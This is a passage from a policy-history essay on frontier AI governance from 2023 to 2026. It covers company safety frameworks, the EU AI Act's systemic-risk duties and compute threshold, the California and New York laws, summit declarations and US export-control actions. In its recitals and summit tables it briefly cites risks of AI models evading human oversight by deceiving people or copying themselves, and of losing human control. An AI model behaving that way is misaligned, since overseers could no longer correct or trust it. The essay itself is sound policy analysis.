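Four more companies joined later, making 20. By December 2025, 12 had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so it has an interest in their success. METR's list included ten of the original 16 companies, but not IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi or Zhipu. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. However, 17 Chinese companies had signed a separate set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024.

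METR found that nine of the twelve published frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. So fewer than half of the 20 signatories had specified when they would stop developing a model, which was the most demanding of their commitments.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are low partly because the comparison is with industries that have had decades of practice. But a company that matched the best of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54%, so inexperience cannot explain the whole shortfall. The scores are also based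 on documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

The detailed findings are more worrying than the totals. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used terms such as "severe" that nobody can measure. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they had. Several judged their own risks relative to those of competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. Some companies had weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why.

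The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that companies had also kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights.

Anthropic's September 2023 policy was the first of its kind and helped inspire the Seoul commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Because Anthropic gave its reasons publicly, it can argue that it followed the Seoul procedure. Companies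 gave the same reason in 2023 for not pausing. The Seoul commitments had not removed that reason, because no company's promise depended on the others keeping theirs.

### Which steps the warnings can explain

ChatGPT complicates every case, because its success frightened researchers and interested politicians at the same time. Rivalry between states is the other main explanation.

| Step | Evidence of a link to the warnings | Other explanations |
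|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit and British institute | Signatories of the 2023 warnings proposed the summit and ran the taskforce | ChatGPT; Britain's search for growth and influence after leaving the EU |
| Security Council meeting | Guterres cited the warnings, and a signatory addressed members | Britain was promoting its summit |
| Hiroshima process | No clear link; it began before the extinction statement | The spread of generative AI |
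| Biden's order | Weak; officials had met company heads before the extinction statement | ChatGPT; the wish to keep America's lead |
| Seoul commitments | Researchers worried about catastrophe developed the idea, and company heads who shared the worry adopted it | Leading companies already had such policies; voluntary rules may delay binding ones |

The evidence that warnings changed policy is strongest for Britain. Ministers still saw no need for special measures when they published their white paper, four months after ChatGPT's release. Between then and June came the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google, the meeting with the company heads and the extinction statement. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited the pause letter in Parliament in arguing that companies should have to show their systems are safe. ChatGPT's popularity alone does not explain why the taskforce's £100 million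 went to safety testing when ministers had promised it for something else. National ambition explains Sunak's choice of a summit and an institute over a law better than the warnings do, since those gave Britain a leading role without driving companies away.

Competition with China has shaped American policy more than the warnings have. The United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release and both of the 2023 warnings, and Biden's executive order combined safety reporting with measures to preserve American leadership in AI.

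In September 2024 the Venice signatories, who included the Chinese policy scholar Xue Lan, asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies. Zhang and colleagues record that a Chinese standards committee published a draft guide to AI emergency response three months later. In February 2025 China's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The timing is consistent with the scientists having influenced Chinese policy, and the guide shares their emphasis on preparing before an emergency. But China has had a national system for all kinds of emergencies since the early 2000s, and the same committee had already named loss of human control as a risk in a draft framework in the month of the Venice statement. Officials were therefore working on the subject before they could have responded to the scientists, some of whom may have been advising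 them all along.

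## How "systemic risk" became a legal duty for AI developers

The commitments that companies signed in Seoul on 21 May 2024 carried no penalties. On the same day, EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act. It requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and lets the European Commission fine them if they do not. The Act's first draft, from three years earlier, did not include this duty.

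### From dangerous uses to dangerous models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law. It sorted AI by what people used it for, banning a few uses and setting strict rules for "high-risk" ones. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the drafting, officials expected high-risk uses to make up 5% to 15% of all applications. If other firms built on a company's model, the company only had to cooperate with them. Sorting by use suited programs trained for one job, but it didn't work for general-purpose models, which have many uses.

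EU governments saw the gap before ChatGPT was released. In 2021, the Slovenian presidency of the EU Council, which represents national governments, explicitly left general-purpose AI out of the law. France proposed including it in 2022. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, the Council agreed to extend some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems. It left the details for later, and a company could avoid the rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

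The European Parliament went further in June 2023. Its text required developers of foundation models, another name for general-purpose models, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to people's safety and rights, the environment and democratic government. In October, Spain, which then held the presidency, proposed tiered rules. European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes a plan in which all foundation models would have to meet transparency requirements and "very capable" ones would have to meet additional ones.

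The term "systemic risk" entered the negotiations in November, when the Commission circulated a compromise to save this plan. EU officials already knew it from the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that makes online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU assess the systemic risks they create. The compromise also shared that law's structure, with light duties for all companies and heavier ones for a few of the largest.

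### The dispute of November 2023

The Commission needed a compromise because France, Germany and Italy had turned against binding rules for foundation models. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported that France and Germany thought the law should address the risks of AI systems in use. A joint paper from the three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters story published by Inquirer.

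Companies had been making a similar case since June, when European executives and Yann LeCun signed an open letter warning that the Parliament's draft would damage Europe's competitiveness without dealing with the real challenges. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, listed the positions in the final week. The French developer Mistral complained about the cost of compliance, and the trade group DigitalEurope opposed tiered rules. An alliance of small and medium-sized digital firms wanted requirements on foundation models. Its members build products on other companies' models, and without such requirements they might be held responsible for faults they could not see or fix.

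The rules had supporters on both sides of the argument about distraction, including the Future of Life Institute and the AI Now Institute, which works mainly on present harms. Yoshua Bengio said that exempting foundation models would go "completely against the European values of protecting the public". The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* suggested that the three governments were trying to shield Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. RCG, a group that studies global catastrophic risks, asked for a separate class of "frontier models", initially defined by training compute and subject to especially strict requirements.

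The public seemed to agree with them. *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) reported a YouGov poll in France, Germany, Italy and Spain in which more than 80% of 1,000 respondents wanted the companies that create models to be liable for damage. Control AI, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for such rules, so its choice of questions may have raised that figure.

The French and German argument is stronger than its critics acknowledged. A model does harm only when somebody uses it, and a law aimed at uses can treat a medical chatbot more strictly than a poetry generator. But such a law handles some dangers poorly. If a model can help design a biological weapon, someone who wants to build one will not register as a high-risk deployer, and the developer is the only firm that can test for the ability before release.

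### How the text changed in eight days

Two leaked or published drafts show how quickly negotiators moved. On 28 November, the presidency sent governments the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which contained what it called "only very limited obligations". The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) followed on 6 December, the day the final talks began.

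| | 28 November draft | 6 December draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the definition | Serious impact on products, capital, services and society, including national security and public health | Significant market impact because of reach, *and* harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Significant market impact because of reach, *or* because of such harm |
| Training compute that triggers the presumption | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 | More than 10^25 |
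| Separate test of reach | 10,000 business users in the EU | None | None |

The new threshold covered models that already existed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found that, as of July 2024, the developer of one model available in the EU had officially reported crossing 10^25 operations, and outsiders estimated that a few other models, including GPT-4, had done so too. A threshold of 10^26 would at first have covered few models or none. The December draft also required top-tier models to undergo standardised evaluation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

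Negotiators settled the question of foundation models within the first 22 hours of the talks, and Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach had prevailed. That is mostly right. France, Germany and Italy got codes that companies could help write, but a legal duty backed those codes. The Parliament adopted the law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*).

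### What the warnings contributed

Governments had begun drafting rules for general-purpose AI in 2022, so the warnings of 2023 cannot explain why the EU regulated it. Most of the urgency came from ChatGPT. The warnings more plausibly influenced which dangers the law emphasises.

Concern about loss of control reached the law through governments' texts, not directly from an open letter. The best evidence is in the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the same words that 28 countries had signed at Bletchley. The recital also warns of models "making copies of themselves" and of a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. The wording of both warnings comes from the G7's code of conduct of 30 October 2023. The Bletchley and G7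 wording was already in the draft of 6 December, about five weeks after Bletchley, and the drafters attributed the list to "international approaches".

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the compute threshold to a different source, a July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies. That paper offered 10^26 operations as "one simple approach" to finding potentially dangerous models. Negotiators had considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold range, which suggests they had no precise reason for the number they chose.

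### The presumption at 10^25 operations

The final definition ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. The harm must also be able to spread "across the value chain", from the model's developer to the firms and people who use it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls under the rules if evaluations show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication.

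The usual estimate of training compute is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, which makes six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

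6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is 3.6 times the threshold. The example model is close to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) listed among the models probably covered. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same text would need 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that a model will cross it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page explains that the rule includes planned models because companies allocate computing resources well before training starts. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

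### Why compute is a weak stand-in for danger

Training compute is useful to regulators because developers know it in advance, outsiders can estimate it, and small firms rarely reach the threshold. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission put the cost of training that reaches the threshold at tens of millions of euros.

A model's danger depends on what it can do and who uses it, and training compute measures neither directly. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimated in 2023 that training methods become 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a model that took 10^25 operations with about a sixteenth as many, or 6 × 10^23, and the new model would not fall under the presumption. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would bring ordinary models above the threshold. The legal definition is relative to the most advanced models,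 so it changes as they improve, but the threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it.

Specialised models are another gap. ESM3, a biology model, was trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, because the Act allows the Commission to consider other properties, such as a model's types of input and output. This is a sensible use of the power to designate, but it depends on someone noticing the model first.

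Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, add that a small model built into critical infrastructure may matter more to society than a huge one that few organisations use. Stanford CRFM had proposed a threshold based on impact for this reason, measured by, for example, the number of users or of applications built on a model. Impact is closer to what the law is meant to address, but regulators can count users only after release, which is too late for risks such as a weapon or a model that escapes control. Compute is most useful for deciding which models to examine first, and is a poor basis for a final judgement about them.

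### The duties and the Code of Practice

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page lists four duties for developers of models with systemic risk, which began on 2 August 2025:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks arising from its development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
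- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Open-source developers get exemptions elsewhere in the Act, but not from these duties.

The phrase "assess and mitigate" is vague, so the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice. Bengio, who had signed both warnings of 2023, was one of the chairs. His role is a more direct link between a person who issued a warning and the text that companies must deal with than any in the earlier cases.

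The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) appeared on 10 July 2025. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that a company decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, identifies the risks and analyses their current level. If the level is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the analysis. The company describes its general method in a framework and applies it to each model in a separate report. Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, except that the company now has to satisfy the Commission.

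Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show that it meets its duties by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

### What the Code put first

Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, points to the Code's broader categories, which include public health, fundamental rights and societal well-being. A developer that concludes its model poses no systemic risk to fundamental rights does not have to assess that risk further.

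| Danger in Recital 110 | Place in the Code |
|---|---|
| Easier access to CBRN weapons | Always assessed |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Always assessed |
| Unintended loss of control; models that copy themselves | Always assessed, as loss of control |
| Disinformation and threats to democratic values | Partly covered by harmful manipulation |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | Only if the developer identifies a systemic risk |
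| Harm to privacy | Only if the developer identifies a systemic risk |
| Major accidents and disruption of critical sectors | Only if the developer identifies a systemic risk, unless one of the four causes them |

This compliance document prioritises the dangers in the 2023 warnings over most of the harms that Gebru and colleagues had complained about.

Hacker and colleagues argue that the AI Act's approach is too narrow because it ties systemic risk to single, very capable models. Researchers in finance look for such risk in the connections between institutions. Hacker and colleagues' framework includes simultaneous failures of many models, discrimination at scale and widespread false outputs. If hundreds of employers and lenders use the same biased model, an applicant rejected by one may be rejected by all of them, whether or not the model is at the frontier. They think the Digital Services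 Act has a better method for identifying systemic risk.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* found a related problem in the words "specific to". OpenAI's published list of GPT-4's risks included bias, disinformation and help with weapons, but most of these risks had already appeared in smaller models. On a strict reading of those words, few of the dangers people worried about in 2023 would be specific to the most advanced systems. The Code avoids this problem by naming its four risks.

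The narrow list is now harder to defend on the grounds that other parts of the Act cover bias in areas such as recruitment and lending, because the EU has delayed those parts. According to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no change to the classification of models with systemic risk or to the 10^25 threshold. So the EU can now enforce its rules on catastrophic misuse well over a year before its main rules on biased decisions apply. The amendments also added a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

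### The Commission's powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, the Commission gained the power to punish developers that ignore them. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, order corrective measures and restrict the model's sale in the EU. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

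The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of a serious incident at OpenAI that July from a company blog post. He wanted officials to use their powers more actively.

On 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported continuing criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement, and in December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI were planned. Even large fines will have little effect if the office cannot examine models as quickly as companies release them.

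### California's first attempt

California, where most of the leading American developers are based, came close to adopting a stricter law than the EU's. State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. An affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill.

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harms.

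Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell supported the bill. LeCun opposed it, as did the computer scientist Andrew Ng and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li. Li feared that developers would avoid sharing open models if they could be liable for what other people did with them, which would hurt universities and small firms. Ng argued, much as France and Germany had, that governments should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

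Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. The first objection is the usual argument against compute thresholds, but it is an odd reason to have no rule at all, since a threshold that misses some dangerous models can still cover others. Heavy industry lobbying is at least as good an explanation for the veto.

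### The laws that followed

Newsom asked Li and two other academics, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead an expert report on frontier AI. In the final version, published in June 2025, they recommended transparency, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting and independent checks on companies' claims. They also found that evidence that AI contributes to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks had grown since the veto. Wiener revised his new bill, SB 53, to follow much of this advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

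New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that June, with support from Hinton and Bengio. It was closer to SB 1047, and investors in AI start-ups campaigned against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments based largely on California's new law.

| Law | Harm threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
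|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Prevent unreasonable risk, keep a shutdown ability, undergo audits | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% for later violations |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
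| RAISE Act, as passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Write a safety plan, withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk, report incidents | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same as SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act apply their main duties only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue whose models take more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Neither law requires a company to keep a dangerous model off the market. A company still chooses its own safeguards, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but the state can now fine it for breaking its published promises or making false statements about risk.

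Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had criticised SB 1047, thought SB 53's drafters had shown restraint. Industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress still opposed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with the EU's voluntary Code of Practice in place of separate state rules, which shows that at least one American company considered the European code less burdensome.

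California and New York both require companies to report serious incidents, but California generally allows 15 days and New York 72 hours. New York's shorter deadline matters most for cyberattacks, because other companies may share the same weakness and have only a few days to fix it.

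## Governments turn towards growth and national security, 2025 to mid-2026

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, ending its compulsory reporting of safety tests. Three days later, he signed a second order telling his advisers to look for anything done under Biden's order that might obstruct the new policy (National Law Review, *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*, 2025). The policy's stated aim was to keep America's lead, with AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (White House, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

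Scientists were no less worried than before. The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out the same month, in time for the next summit, in Paris.

### The Paris summit

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders that his subject was AI opportunity, and that safety had been the theme of an earlier summit. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, set out four aims for the administration: to keep American AI the world's standard, avoid rules that could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", keep AI free of ideological bias and make sure it created jobs. He also said that restricting AI would unfairly help established companies, as critics of the extinction warnings had also argued. Newspapers remembered his line that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing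 about safety", which is recorded in the Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

The dangers Vance saw in AI came from rival states. He warned, DW reported, that countries buying cheap technology from authoritarian governments were "chaining" themselves to a master that would seize their information infrastructure. President Macron agreed that Europe had too much red tape but defended regulation, saying "we need these rules for AI to move forward".

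The AI Action Summit's final text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), gave safety one paragraph. In it, the signatories praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". They named no other risk as such. At the AI Seoul Summit (2024), ministers had said they looked forward to the finished scientific report and hoped to have proposals on severe-risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement mentions neither the report nor the thresholds.

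The signatories were more interested in access to AI, open models, jobs and the environment. They planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work, and they discussed its energy use for the first time at one of these summits. People who had complained in 2023 that talk of extinction crowded out everything else had some reason to welcome this, although the text was voluntary, like its predecessors.

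The US and the UK did not sign. The Americans had reportedly objected to the words "sustainable and inclusive AI", according to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit*. The British government told reporters that it agreed with much of the statement but found too little in it on the harder questions of national security and too little "practical clarity on global governance". Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington's lead. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who found it hard to tell exactly what ministers disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the decision partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

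### New names for the safety institutes

Three days after the summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on "bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

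Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and this was mostly true. The institute had tested models for dangerous abilities since 2023, and the announcement named no project that would end. Research on bias continued elsewhere in Kyle's department, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The institute did not drop loss of control either. Ten days later, in a statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) cited the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio for the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" as well as from misuse, and said Britain must not ignore those risks.

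After its change of name, the British institute's remit therefore still covered the experts' gravest warning but no longer covered present harms. The AI Now Institute raised a different concern in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). It saw the British institute's new partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI, which carry their own security risks.

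The American institute changed more. On 3 June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The center would keep making voluntary testing agreements with companies, but focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its new jobs were to assess rival countries' AI systems, look for hidden back doors in them and defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

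Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, was reassured, believing that the institute's "core mission" continued under another name, as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. Both descriptions fit part of the announcement. Tests for weapons and cyber risks continued, but Lutnick's examples omit loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" seems chosen to exclude it. The renamed institute must also oppose foreign regulation, which will make it harder to persuade foreign governments that its findings are neutral.

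### Delhi and the shrinking list of risks

The fourth summit met in New Delhi on 18 and 19 February 2026. According to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), India wanted to widen the discussion from frontier risks to economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) names no severe or catastrophic risk. It says that understanding "potential security aspects remains important" and recommends voluntary, industry-led measures. Its signatories "take note" six times, each time of a non-binding charter, platform or guide.

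| Summit | Risks named | What the signatories agreed to do | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control, especially through cyberattacks and biotechnology; also bias, privacy and deceptive content | Identify risks together, develop national policies, support research, meet again | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China |
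| Seoul, May 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself | Work on thresholds for severe risk; cooperate through safety institutes | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers); China signed neither text |
| Paris, February 2025 | Harm to information integrity | Widen access to AI; study its effects on jobs and energy use | 57 countries by name, including China and India, plus international bodies and other organisations; not the US or UK |
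| Delhi, February 2026 | No severe risk; general remarks on security and on demand for energy and resources | Cooperate on access, skills, science and growth through voluntary schemes | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, UK and China |

Two more endorsers later brought the Delhi total to 91, by the count in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

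The texts may have grown weaker partly because more countries had to agree on them. The most detailed one, from Seoul, had few signatories, and China was not among them. But China, India and the US had all accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, so the number of countries cannot be the whole explanation. The hosts also had different priorities. A government whose researchers can hardly get access to computing power may reasonably worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about a model escaping control in California.

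The Delhi declaration also casts doubt on Britain's explanation for refusing to sign the Paris statement. Britain objected that the Paris text covered too little about national security, but the Delhi text was hardly better on that point, and both Britain and the US signed it. A wish to stay close to Washington explains Britain's two decisions better than the wording does, though two decisions are limited evidence.

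### Washington's sudden interest in frontier models

American policy changed again in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. The company withheld it from the public and gave access to a few partners so that they could fix their systems first. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reported that by early May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models.

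Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but refused a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump said that day that America was ahead and that he did not want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead", as quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). On 2 June he signed a milder version in private. It cut the government's proposed period of early access from 90 days to 30, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

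The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks officials to set up a process that works like this:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be at cyber operations to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests are classified.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
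3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The total delay can be longer than 30 days because the public release usually comes after the partners' period of access. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. Just Security pointed out that the president could not have created a licensing scheme without a law, new or existing, that gave him the power.

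Export controls gave the government such a power. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*, in the legal journal Lawfare). One was Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality, so the ban cut off all users. The models returned on 1 July.

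OpenAI cooperated with the government before it had to. On 26 June it confirmed that only a limited group of organisations vetted by the government would get its GPT-5.6 models at first, but said it did not want this to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials were now deciding which companies could use new frontier models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). In the same report, a White House official denied that the government approved releases.

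Conner and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from a think tank close to the Democrats, both call the result a de facto licensing system. The claim is more persuasive because the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the right, reached the same view in June. The label is accurate about the power that officials now have, because a company that has seen a rival's best model disappear will not treat a request as optional. But it makes the procedure sound more formal than it is, since a normal licensing system has published criteria and some way to appeal. Officials reportedly finished their framework in early August, but by mid-October they still had not published it, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models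 with other governments. Such a restriction could be a serious problem for the British institute, which depends on voluntary access to American models.

### Expert warnings or security agencies

Under an order of June 2026, the US government arranged to examine the most capable AI models before release. Researchers had asked for this since 2023 and may have contributed to the decision, but the rest of the evidence points to the influence of the security agencies. The order does not cite any expert warning or mention loss of control, biological weapons or extinction. The NSA sets its test for a dangerous model, which measures only cyber capabilities. The order asks officials to consult the Commerce Department, but it does not mention CAISI, the department's centre for testing such models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises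 the order's treatment of AI in terms a security agency would use, as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector".

Mythos also gave officials a working example, which three years of letters had not. The Al Habtoor Research Centre describes the fear it raised of automated attacks that could hit thousands of systems at once. The warning that mattered here came from Anthropic, about its own product, and officials could check it.

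Some people inside the administration may have shared the experts' wider concerns. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a reaction calling the order a "fairly major win for the safety contingent" over Sacks's allies. If some officials did share those concerns, the experts' ideas may already have been available when Mythos created a need for them. This account is plausible, but nobody has produced documents to support it.

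Fear of cyberattacks probably played a larger part in the withdrawal of Anthropic's models than a wish to punish the company, since officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, in the newsletter Transformer, suggests that officials were punishing Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the administration for almost a year over limits on military uses of Claude. That quarrel may have made officials harsher.

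### The case for the turn and the experts' reply

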